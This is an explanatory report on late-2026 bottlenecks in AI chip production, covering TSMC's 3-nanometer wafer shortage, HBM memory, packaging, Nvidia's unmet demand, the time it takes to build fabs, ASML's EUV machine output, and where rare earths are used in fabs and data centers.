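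The timing was partly a result of N3's slow start. Its first version, which TSMC began selling in 2023, had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. A revised version, N3E, needed far fewer EUV layers and was cheaper, so more designers adopted it. Phone and PC chip companies are normally the first to move to a new node, which frees up capacity on the old one. But according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), most high-end phone and PC chips had yet to move to the 2-nanometer generation, so these companies and the new adopters wanted N3 at the same time.

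Chip designers had few alternatives to TSMC. TrendForce notes that Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at 3 nanometers, and that companies finalize most designs one to three years in advance. A designer that found TSMC full in 2026 could not move that year's chip to another manufacturer.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 percent for 2025, because they include processors and networking chips as well as accelerators, and they cover only N3, which was less than half of the advanced wafers in Epoch AI's total. The change is still large, since Epoch AI thought it likely that Apple alone used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four AI chip designers combined.

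These shares are modeled, so on their own they are no stronger evidence than the earlier ones. But Chiam and colleagues also give evidence that the lines are full. They expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100 percent of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and they report that TSMC was moving some production steps to other fabs to make room. TSMC had no cleanroom space for more equipment, and they did not expect it to fully meet demand for the next two years.

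### How many wafers phones could give up

Until TSMC has more capacity, AI companies can get more N3 wafers only if other customers get fewer. The extra wafers would most likely come from phone chips, which Chiam and colleagues expected to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC gave 5 percent of these to AI, or about 22,000 wafers, it could make roughly 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7, and with 25 percent it could make about 1.5 million more.

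Some of this could happen without a bidding war. Phone companies had placed orders expecting sales to grow slightly in 2026. But the memory shortage was raising phone prices, and by March there were signs that sales would instead fall by a little over 10 percent. Weaker sales would lead phone companies to cancel orders for wafers, which AI chip designers could then use. TSMC also has reasons to favor the AI designers, because their large, complex chips bring in more money and account for most of its growth.

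If AI takes 86 percent of N3 output in 2027, only 14 percent will remain for phones, computers and everything else. Taking all of that would increase AI's supply of N3 wafers by only about a sixth. Some phone chips will have moved to the next node by then, so their makers will not need those wafers. Logic was a soft constraint in 2025 because AI companies could outbid phone companies for wafers, but in 2027 there will be few left to win. Turning those wafers into accelerators will also require HBM and packaging.

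### Memory

HBM competes for factory space with ordinary DRAM, the memory used in phones, computers and servers. The same three companies make most of both. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

This is partly because an HBM die needs space for the vertical connections that run through the stack and for a much wider interface to the logic die, so it holds fewer bits in the same area. Manufacturers also lose more of their output, because one bad die can ruin a whole stack. The ratio could approach four with HBM4, which the industry began adopting in 2026. Nvidia and other customers want HBM4 to run at speeds that the memory companies, Micron in particular, have struggled to reach with acceptable yields.

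HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so every extra bit of HBM leaves the rest of the market with about three fewer bits. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, HBM would make up only about 9 percent of the memory bits customers wanted in 2026. At that threefold ratio, it would need more than a fifth of the memory wafers.

This also limits how much a slump in consumer electronics could help. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by 25 percent, the ordinary memory no longer needed would equal nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. But the same wafers would yield only about a third as many bits of HBM, or roughly a quarter of that demand, and manufacturers would need time to switch. The analysts expected shipments to fall by only 10 to 15 percent, which they thought memory companies had already planned for.

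Memory companies also have no clear financial reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable, but as the shortage spread, ordinary DRAM prices rose so steeply that profit margins caught up with those on HBM, which suppliers had sold under earlier contracts. Chiam and colleagues expected AI companies to have to pay more for additional HBM, especially in 2027 contracts.

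The amount of HBM in each accelerator is also rising. Rubin has 50 percent more than the original Blackwell chips, and a later version, Rubin Ultra, is due to have about four times as much as Rubin. Memory companies would have to produce far more HBM even if the number of accelerators stayed the same.

### Packaging in 2026

Analysts disagree about how scarce packaging still is. Chiam and colleagues describe CoWoS as "tight but easing." They say TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers, since extra lines would have no dies to package. If so, packaging will probably never look abundant, even when it isn't what limits production.

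TrendForce was more pessimistic in April 2026, describing a shortage that had lasted since 2023 and had spread to substrates, packaging materials and production equipment. TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent by 2027, but TrendForce expected the severe shortage to ease only slightly by then.

Both accounts mention the same alternatives to TSMC for packaging. Packaging companies such as Amkor and SPIL can do some of the work, and Intel offers a rival process called EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt for some of their chips. These options make packaging easier to expand than N3 logic, for which designers have no comparable alternative.

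An input can also limit one company's production while another company has enough of it. TrendForce reports that Nvidia recognized the shortages early and reserved large amounts of wafers, packaging, HBM and the special glass cloth used in substrates. Google was slower to secure some components, which held back its chip production. If Google is short of a component because Nvidia reserved so much of it, more supply for Google might mean less for Nvidia.

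### Nvidia's supply gap

Nvidia gave the clearest sign of unmet demand on August 26, 2026. It forecast that revenue would grow about 70 percent in its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of calendar 2027. Analysts had expected 44 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling, but that Nvidia could not get enough supply.

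Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the gap between Nvidia's supply and demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts then expected revenue of about $411 billion in fiscal 2027. Doubling that would give $822 billion, which is $123 billion more than the $699 billion that 70 percent growth would give. The gap includes processors and networking chips, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of missing accelerators.

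On November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier, and raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Together with its forecast for the final quarter, Nvidia's results imply revenue of about $424 billion for fiscal 2027. Supply has improved, but if customers still want twice that much in fiscal 2028, demand will exceed supply by about $106 billion, which is most of the earlier gap.

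EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that on December 1 Nvidia CFO Kress repeated the forecast and said demand still exceeded supply. In August, according to CFO Dive, she had said supply would "remain a bottleneck" until at least the end of fiscal 2028, which would be January 2028.

The gap may be overstated. Customers' forecasts are not firm orders, and buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need, hoping for a larger allocation. Martin notes that Nvidia also uses its own money to help some customers, including AI companies, pay for their purchases, so part of the demand depends on Nvidia's willingness to finance it. A company also risks little by telling investors that supply alone limits its sales.

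But Nvidia has also acted on its forecast. By October 25 it had $390 billion in supply commitments, which would be very expensive if the demand did not appear. Buyers' experiences are also broadly consistent with a shortage. Some of the resellers Martin interviewed reported waits of eight months to a year. Others were waiting 12 to 16 weeks for systems from Dell, although Supermicro had stocked up on certain models and could ship them in about two weeks. In March, Chiam and colleagues had found that rental prices were rising even for Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. High rents mean that working accelerators are scarce, but the cause could be a lack of chips or a lack of powered buildings to put them in.

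Nvidia's own explanation is mainly about chip components. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that the whole supply chain was under strain, but memory was the biggest constraint the company named. Kress said that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year." Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reports that Nvidia therefore expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75 percent in the July quarter to 71.5 percent in the quarter ending in January. The margin in the quarter between them was 74.9 percent, above the forecast of 74 percent.

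The price rise is especially informative because Nvidia is a powerful customer. It has close relationships with all three memory companies and orders further ahead than most of its rivals, yet it is still paying much more for memory and getting less than it wants. N3 wafers may be just as scarce, but TSMC's prices might not rise to reflect it, because TSMC can ration wafers by choosing which customers to serve. The evidence from late 2026 therefore suggests that memory is Nvidia's scarcest component, with N3 logic close behind. A large increase in HBM alone would probably not close the gap, because the extra accelerators would also need N3 wafers from lines that are already full.

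## How fast chip factories can expand

Unless demand falls, the shortages of N3 wafers and memory will last until manufacturers can make more. How soon they can do so depends on lead time, the time between deciding to add supply and receiving it. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks in less than a year, but a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, gave analysts that figure in January 2026, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

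With such a long lead time, a manufacturer has to build for demand it can only forecast, and a mistake takes years to correct. Suppose that supply and demand are equal today, and that a manufacturer plans for growth of 30 percent a year but demand grows by 50 percent. (These numbers are invented.) When the new capacity opens, the share of demand it cannot meet will be:

shortfall = 1 − (1.3 ÷ 1.5)ᵀ

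Here T is the lead time in years. A lead time of two and a half years leaves a shortfall of 30 percent, while eight months leaves about 9 percent and lets the manufacturer correct its plans sooner. Amazon has built some data centers in eight months, Dylan Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, the research firm that described the N3 shortage that month.

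### From empty site to working fab

A chipmaker first needs a site with enough power and water. It then builds a cleanroom, where filters keep dust away from the wafers, and installs the manufacturing machines, which the industry calls tools. Engineers adjust the hundreds of process steps until enough of the chips work. Finally, in a step called qualification, customers test chips from the new line before accepting them in volume.

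Some of this work can overlap. A chipmaker can order tools while the cleanroom is under construction, but it can't install them until the room is ready. Once it has a site, the remaining time is roughly:

time = max(cleanroom, tool delivery) + installation + tuning and qualification

Here "max" means the longer of the two times. If the cleanroom takes 18 months and the tools take 12, getting the tools sooner saves no time. If the tools take 24 months instead, the finished cleanroom stands empty for six months.

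Installation, tuning and qualification should take most of a year at TSMC's second fab in Arizona. In October 2026 the building was complete and TSMC was installing tools, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which includes a Chinese translation of TSMC's earnings call that month. EUV machines are especially slow to install. ASML builds and tests each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and flies it to the customer on several planes. Patel says rebuilding and retesting it there takes many months.

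In March 2026 TSMC's main difficulty was a lack of cleanroom space for more N3 equipment. By October equipment supply was tight too, according to TSMC's chief financial officer, who said the company was working with its suppliers well in advance.

### What TSMC is building

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, compared with $41 billion in 2025. It said in October that it was too early to give a figure for later years, but it expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. The average forecast for 2027 among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg was $75 billion, 张 reports.

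Press reports disagree about how many plants TSMC has under construction. *台积Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (三立新聞網, 2026) gives nearly 25, while *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) gives nearly 20. The lower number fits better with the earnings call, where Wei said that over the next few years TSMC would build 13 plants in Taiwan, for advanced chips and packaging, and another five or six abroad.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. It has made an exception for N3, with four new fabs planned or under way:

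| N3 fab | Status in October 2026 | Volume production planned |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

The Arizona date is slightly earlier than TSMC had planned. The additional Tainan fab is due 15 to 20 months after its announcement, which is faster than the two to three years Wei cited. TSMC may have started preparing before the announcement, and it was already working on another N3 fab in Tainan.

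Some measures can add capacity sooner than building a new fab. TSMC is converting N5 equipment to N3, getting more wafers out of its existing fabs, and shifting work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines. But equipment converted to N3 no longer makes N5 wafers, which Nvidia needs for Blackwell. TSMC also expects to more than double its capacity for N2, the node after N3, in 2027. That should free some N3 wafers as phone chips move to N2.

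Wei would not predict when supply would catch up with demand. 郑 reports that he said in October that the gap was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

TSMC says that demand exceeds supply even after it allows for limits on its customers' finances, data centers and electricity. It has sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centers. These checks help protect it from inflated forecasts, which could leave it with empty fabs.

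박 also reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Less capacity is left to shift from phones and PCs to AI, so AI's growth depends more on new fabs.

### Whether TSMC has been too cautious

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, blames the shortage on TSMC's reluctance to invest. TSMC's capital spending rose sharply in 2021 and was then roughly flat, with small declines in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the big cloud companies responded by hugely increasing their own spending. Fabs take two to three years to build, so any that TSMC had started in 2023 would have been producing chips by 2025 or 2026.

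When Thompson wrote in January 2026, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. The midpoint was 32 percent more than it spent in 2025, but cloud companies' spending was growing faster. Wei said the new money would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and would mainly affect supply in 2028 and 2029. Thompson therefore expected TSMC to keep holding back the AI industry.

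Thompson still considers TSMC's caution rational. Nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are for buildings and equipment, which continue even if orders stop. Too much capacity would also lower prices for years. Wei told analysts that he was "very nervous" about the spending and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure."

But if TSMC builds too little, its customers lose revenue they could have earned from AI. Thompson believes TSMC has passed its risk on to them and would invest much more only if it feared losing orders to a competitor such as Samsung or Intel.

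The timing supports Thompson's explanation of the shortage, but the claim about competition is less certain. By October TSMC had raised the midpoint of its 2026 spending plan to $62 billion, 51 percent more than in 2025, even though Samsung and Intel were still behind it at 3 nanometers that spring. Competition may have influenced the plan somewhat, since Wei also told analysts that TSMC did not want to leave business for others.

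Customers can also take on some of the risk. Nvidia backed its early reservations of N3 wafers with orders it could not cancel and perhaps deposits, according to Patel. Longer guarantees could make TSMC more willing to build, but they would have to cover several years of production, because a fab that is busy for only one year will not earn back its cost.

Caution can also compound along the supply chain. Patel describes each company building somewhat less than its customers want, because it is less confident about AI than they are. If three suppliers in a row each planned for 90 percent of what their customers requested, the last would build enough for only 73 percent of the original demand. TSMC can't make up for this with its own spending if its suppliers have too few machines to sell.

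### ASML and its suppliers

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 standard, low-NA EUV machines that year. It planned to increase this capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was considering another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. TSMC plans to start using the newer high-NA machines, which print finer patterns, in 2030.

By October ASML had come to expect its planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and it was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 percent increase, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

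ASML faces much the same risk as TSMC. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that interest in a future order is not a sale, and that customers can change their forecasts before ASML delivers the machines. ASML has to commit money and staff before it knows whether those forecasts will hold.

ASML's factory space is not the immediate obstacle. Statementdog's summary of its July call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), reports that the 30 percent increases require no new cleanroom. For the longer term, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

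The supply of parts is harder to expand. Patel divides an EUV machine into four main components: the light source, the optics, and two moving stages, one for the photomask and one for the wafer. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. The photomask stage comes from Connecticut, and the other two components come from Europe.

The German company Carl Zeiss is the main supplier of the optics, which include about 18 mirrors per machine by Patel's estimate. At that rate, making 65 machines a year takes around 1,200 mirrors, too few for ordinary mass production. Tiny defects in a mirror's coating or errors in its shape can make it useless. Patel thinks Zeiss probably has fewer than 1,000 people doing this work, and their skills are so specialized that the company can't quickly train more.

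ASML can also increase chip production by upgrading machines that its customers already own to process more wafers per hour. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. A faster EUV machine increases output only if the rest of the fab can keep up.

### How many machines a gigawatt needs

Patel argues that EUV machines will become the tightest limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. The argument starts from an estimate of how many machines it takes to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data center full of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators:

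- **Wafers:** The chips require about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
- **Exposures:** An N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million.
- **Machine output:** An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time.

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the calculation is:

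passes per machine = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = about 591,000 a year

machines = 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 = about 3.4

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines. They would cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center would cost about $50 billion. They would also make enough chips for another gigawatt each year for many years. The 65 machines that ASML can build in 2026 could therefore support about 19 gigawatts of new data centers annually.

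Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more after that, up to about 100 in 2030, brings the total to roughly 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts' worth of chips a year.

The result depends heavily on how fast the machines run. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and ignores improvements in the machines to keep the calculation simple. If the machines averaged 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only 2.5 of them. ASML is selling both faster machines and upgrades for old ones, so 75 is probably too low for 2030.

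Memory could instead raise the estimate, because newer generations use more EUV layers, according to Statementdog's summary of the ASML call. The memory and N5 wafers account for 900,000 of the 2 million passes, or about five per wafer. One extra pass for each memory wafer would raise the requirement from 3.4 machines to 3.7.

Patel's forecast for ASML already looks low. Under its July plans, ASML could make about 110 low-NA machines in 2028, more than Patel expected in 2030. The higher output has a limited effect on the 2030 total, because most machines in use then will be older. If ASML made 110 a year from 2028, chipmakers would have about 755 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts a year.

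Newer accelerators do more work per watt, so the same limit in gigawatts allows more compute over time. The number of wafers needed per gigawatt can also change with the design, so an estimate for Rubin may not apply to its successors.

By Patel's own figures, the world's EUV machines were far from limiting AI in 2026. The 250 to 300 in use could make chips for about 80 gigawatts a year if they all made AI chips, four times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add that year. Most were making other chips, though, and a chipmaker can't easily switch a machine that is already in use to N3 or HBM.

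This limit would constrain AI companies if they came close to their stated goals. Patel cites OpenAI's goal of 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade and Elon Musk's goal of 100, and thinks Anthropic and Google probably each need about as much as OpenAI. Together the four would need 256 gigawatts a year, more than all the machines could supply. But the companies might not be able to pay for that much.

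ASML warned in October that chipmakers want more EUV machines for 2027 and 2028 than it plans to build. Some new cleanrooms could therefore be ready before their machines arrive. This could slow the growth of chip production well before AI needs most of the world's EUV machines.

### Alternatives to TSMC

Thompson wants AI companies to help make Samsung and Intel into real competitors to TSMC. But no chip designer wants to be the first to leave TSMC. Getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, and a designer that switches risks a slower product, a missed launch or worse customer service. Manufacturing is a small part of the cost of a finished system, so a lower manufacturing price does little to offset those risks. As long as designers stay with TSMC, Intel lacks the large outside customer it needs to justify more investment.

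A chip designer that committed to Intel or Samsung in late 2026 would probably wait until 2028 or later for large volumes. Both companies also buy their EUV machines from ASML, as TSMC does. If ASML has too few to sell, each machine that goes to Samsung leaves one fewer for TSMC. Intel and Samsung would therefore add less to total capacity in 2027 and 2028 than their spending might suggest, except where they already have spare machines.

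Chipmakers could also use older fabs, since they can produce 7-nanometer chips without EUV. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel notes that Nvidia's B100 does only about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the A100, a 7-nanometer chip. If the gap is that small, old fabs might add a lot of compute.

Dylan Patel replies that arithmetic speed is a poor guide, because companies split large models across many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran one of its models on 160 GPUs at a time. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, but at about one terabyte per second between chips and a tenth of that between racks. Chips made on older nodes each have less computing power, so more of the data has to travel over the slow connections.

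As evidence, Patel says that Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper. But both chips use the same generation of process technology, so this gap comes from design and networking. A new 7-nanometer chip could copy some of those improvements. Patel accepts that companies may turn to older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

The packaging alternatives from Amkor, SPIL and Intel may be less useful for the largest accelerators. The industry measures large packages against the biggest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, 26 by 33 millimeters. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times that size and that he believed no other company could. TSMC is developing packages nine and 14 times that size. Its dominance in packaging also makes its American fabs less independent, because chips made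 in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing as of January 2026.

The most ambitious new project is Terafab, which Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX started to make their own chips. TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing a partnership. Wei said that several arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. Such a plant could bring new investment and perhaps a new site, possibly in Texas, where TSMC is separately considering an expansion. But it would leave customers just as reliant on TSMC.

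Terafab would also need machines from ASML. According to Patel, Musk has said he wants to make a million wafers a month, more than any company makes on a single node. If these were N3 wafers, each needing 20 EUV passes, Terafab would need about 400 EUV machines at the speed Patel assumes, more than all the world's chipmakers had in early 2026.

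## Where rare earths are used in making and running AI chips

Besides EUV machines, a new fab needs thousands of motors, pumps and coated parts, many of which contain rare earths. A fab may also use up a rare earth while processing wafers or leave a trace of it in the chip. Equipment in data centers and power plants contains rare earths too. News reports often treat rare earths as a single ingredient of chips. For example, Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, refers to the rare earths "required to manufacture semiconductors."

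AI hardware is a small part of the rare earth market. Magnets are the largest use worldwide, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (2026). In the United States, catalysts are the largest use, mostly for oil refining, vehicle exhausts and chemical plants. Magnets and metal alloys come next, followed by glass and polishing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

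### Cerium for polishing wafers

Cerium oxide, or ceria, is the clearest example of a rare earth consumed in making chips. Manufacturers polish each wafer many times so that new layers start on a flat surface. They press the wafer against a moving pad while a slurry of water, chemicals and abrasive particles flows between the two. The particles can be ceria, silica or alumina.

Ceria is especially good at removing the silicon dioxide that insulates neighboring transistors from each other. To make this insulation, manufacturers etch trenches into the silicon, fill them with silicon dioxide, and polish away the excess until they reach a protective layer of silicon nitride. Ceria bonds briefly with the silicon dioxide and pulls some of it away. With the right additives, a ceria slurry can remove the oxide dozens of times as fast as the nitride, so polishing almost stops when it reaches the nitride.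 An ordinary silica slurry removes the oxide only a few times as fast as the nitride.

The amounts of ceria are small. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that each polish uses 200 milliliters of slurry containing 1 percent ceria by weight, and that a wafer goes through five of these polishes. Each wafer then needs about 10 grams of ceria, which costs less than 2 cents at the 2025 price of $1.71 a kilogram. The 3.8 million advanced logic wafers that the world made in 2025 would have needed 38 metric tons. American mines alone produced an estimated 51,000 tons of rare earth oxides that year, and roughly half of the rare earth content at Mountain Pass in California, the main American mine, is cerium.

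Slurry is harder to replace than the cerium in it. Slurry makers need very pure ceria with particles of uniform size, because one oversized grain can scratch a wafer. A fab also has to test a new slurry at length before using it in production. A serious shortage is therefore more likely to start at a plant that makes slurry or purifies ceria than at a mine.

Fabs generally use slurry once and then drain it. The particles clump and settle over time, so a fab can't store finished slurry for years, although a slurry maker can store dry cerium oxide. Silica can replace cerium oxide in some steps. Older processes used silica for the trenches too, with an extra masking and etching step, but an advanced fab returning to this method would have to retune and requalify its process.

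### In the chip and on its board

A finished AI accelerator contains very little rare earth material. In an advanced transistor, the gate switches the current on and off, and its main insulating layer is hafnium oxide, which is not a rare earth compound. Some manufacturing processes add lanthanum, which is a rare earth, in an oxide layer about a nanometer thick or less. This layer changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, so designers can combine fast and power-saving transistors on the same chip. Chipmakers don't publish their full recipes, so it is unclear how many of the processes used for AI chips include this step.

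A layer of lanthanum oxide one nanometer thick over a whole 300-millimeter wafer would weigh:

707 cm² × 0.0000001 cm × 6.5 g/cm³ = about 0.0005 grams

All the advanced logic wafers made in 2025 would together contain less than 2 kilograms of lanthanum. Even if the process wasted 99 percent of the lanthanum, making them would take under 200 kilograms. Manufacturers can also adjust the switching voltage without lanthanum by changing the metal in the gate, but the smallest transistors lack the space for this.

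Scandium is used in some chips, mainly those for radio. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten global chipmaking supply chains*, its main use in electronics is scandium aluminum nitride, a material for filters that separate radio frequencies. Phones need these filters, but AI accelerators do not because they have no radio. In February 2026, Wallstreetcn's *The supply of rare earths in the United States has worsened again!* reported that a scandium shortage threatened the American chip supply chain. Such a shortage could hurt chip companies without directly affecting accelerators.

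The circuit boards around the accelerator may be more exposed to a rare earth shortage. An AI server carries thousands of ceramic capacitors, small components that store charge and keep the voltage steady when a chip's power use suddenly changes. Most are made of barium titanate, and manufacturers commonly add a small amount of dysprosium, yttrium or holmium to slow the movement of defects that would make the capacitor fail. A manufacturer can sometimes switch between these elements, but it has to reformulate and test the ceramic. Leaving them all out would shorten the capacitor's life. Unlike the rare earths in a fab's magnets, these elements go into every new server, so capacitor makers need a steady supply.

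### Magnets in factory machines

Most of the rare earth material in a fab is probably in its machines, much of it in permanent magnets. The strongest common type is an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, and the pure compound is about 27 percent neodymium by weight. For a given volume, it stores roughly ten times as much magnetic energy as a good ferrite magnet, which is mostly iron oxide, so motors with neodymium magnets can be smaller and lighter for the same force.

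The strength of neodymium magnets matters most in the wafer stage of a lithography machine. The stage has to move the wafer to a new position for each exposure, often more than a hundred times per wafer, and align it to within a few nanometers. Coils push against rows of permanent magnets, so the stage floats without contact that would cause friction or shed particles. Weaker magnets would require more current, which would heat the stage and make its position less accurate. Neodymium magnets are also common in wafer-handling robots, vacuum pumps, and the chambers that deposit metal films.

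Equipment makers don't publish how much magnet material each machine contains, but their machines can't use a large share of the world's magnets. If each of the 65 EUV machines that ASML can make in 2026 contained a metric ton of magnets, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be 65 tons. MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, plans to reach a capacity of about 10,000 tons of magnets a year with a plant that should begin commissioning in 2028. S&P Global lists advanced chip fabrication among the uses that the plant would supply.

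A large world market for magnets doesn't guarantee that a machine maker can get ones of the shape and strength it needs. China makes 95 percent of finished permanent magnets, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*.

Magnets rarely wear out. A motor's bearings or electrical insulation usually fail first, and a technician can sometimes reuse the magnets. A fab may therefore run an existing machine for many years without needing new magnets, apart from those in spare motors.

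Some magnets also contain dysprosium or terbium, heavy rare earths that help them keep their magnetism when hot. Car motors often need this heat resistance, but many motors in a fab run in cool, controlled conditions and may not. Magnet makers are reducing their use of heavy rare earths. S&P Global notes that neodymium-praseodymium oxide, which contains only light rare earths, can reduce reliance on heavy ones in magnets. This helps because China's April 2025 controls covered dysprosium and terbium, but not neodymium on its own.

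### Yttrium in etching chambers

Yttrium protects the inside of the machines that etch wafers. These machines use a plasma (an electrically charged gas) that often contains fluorine. Fluorine removes silicon well because the two form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that pumps can carry away. But the plasma also attacks the chamber walls, and flakes from the walls can ruin chips.

Yttrium also forms a fluoride, but one that stays solid at the chamber's temperature. Manufacturers therefore coat the walls and other exposed parts with yttrium oxide or a related compound. A coating 0.15 millimeters thick on one square meter of parts contains about 750 grams of yttrium oxide. A fab with 1,000 chambers, each with one square meter of coated parts, would have about three-quarters of a ton in use.

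A fab gradually consumes the yttrium in its machines because the coating wears away. The fab has to clean the parts and eventually recoat or replace them. How often it does this depends on the plasma and on how many particles the process can tolerate.

Aluminum oxide can replace yttrium oxide in chamber coatings, and was used in older chambers, but it generally erodes faster and produces more particles. Some newer coatings combine yttrium with aluminum or fluorine. They perform better but still require yttrium. *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026) describes substitutes for yttrium in general as much less effective. The United States has no fully commercial plant for separating or refining yttrium.

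The case for the importance of rare earths in fabs is strong for ceria in polishing and yttrium in etching, but many other steps rely on ordinary acids, solvents and gases. Popular accounts can overstate the role of rare earths. For example, DiskMFR's *Rare Earth Elements Explained by a Semiconductor Expert*, a vendor's blog post, presents them as a way to resist or control chemical reactions in deposition, etching, cleaning and polishing.

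### TSMC's search for different motors

Reuters was the first to report, on October 22, 2026, that TSMC was looking for alternatives to rare earth parts in its factory equipment (republished in Smith, 2026, as *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say*). Three industry executives whom TSMC had briefed said the company had asked suppliers about using motors without rare earths in factory automation equipment. One of them attributed the effort to concern that China might disrupt supplies, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths* (2026).

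Two of the three executives said the discussions were at an early stage and had not led to large-scale adoption, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). TSMC did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The story shows that TSMC takes the risk seriously, but it is not evidence that a magnet shortage was already holding back production.

Automation equipment, which includes the vehicles and robots that carry wafers around the fab, is a sensible place to start replacing rare-earth magnets. A vehicle on an overhead rail has to stop accurately, but not to within a few nanometers, so it can tolerate a heavier or less precise motor than a lithography machine can. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Discusses Fab Motors That Avoid China-Sourced Rare Earths* (2026), some permanent-magnet motors can use ferrite magnets. Induction motors and some reluctance motors need no permanent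 magnets because they create magnetic forces with electric current and shaped steel.

Even these changes would take time, because a heavier motor may need stronger rails, a different power supply or new control software, and TSMC would have to test the result without interrupting production. Specifying new motors for fabs still under construction would be easier than replacing the ones in working fabs. Neither step would remove the rare earths from wafer stages or etching chambers.

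### In data centers and power plants

Once an accelerator reaches a data center, the rare earths it relies on are mostly in the equipment around it:

| Equipment | Main rare earths | What they do | Typical replacement | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | Neodymium, some dysprosium | Magnets move the arm and spin the discs | About five years | Solid-state drives |
| Fans and cooling pumps | Neodymium, in some motors | Magnets turn the motor | When bearings or electronics fail | Ferrite or induction motors |
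| Optical amplifiers | Erbium | Strengthens light signals in long fibers | With the amplifier | Other amplifier types |
| Optical isolators | Often terbium or gadolinium | Keep reflected light out of lasers | With the optical module | Lasers that tolerate reflections |
| Gas turbine blades | Yttrium | Stabilizes a heat-resistant coating | About 24,000 running hours | Other stabilizers, often less durable |
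| Solid oxide fuel cells | Scandium or yttrium | Help oxygen ions cross the cell | About five years | Other electrolytes |

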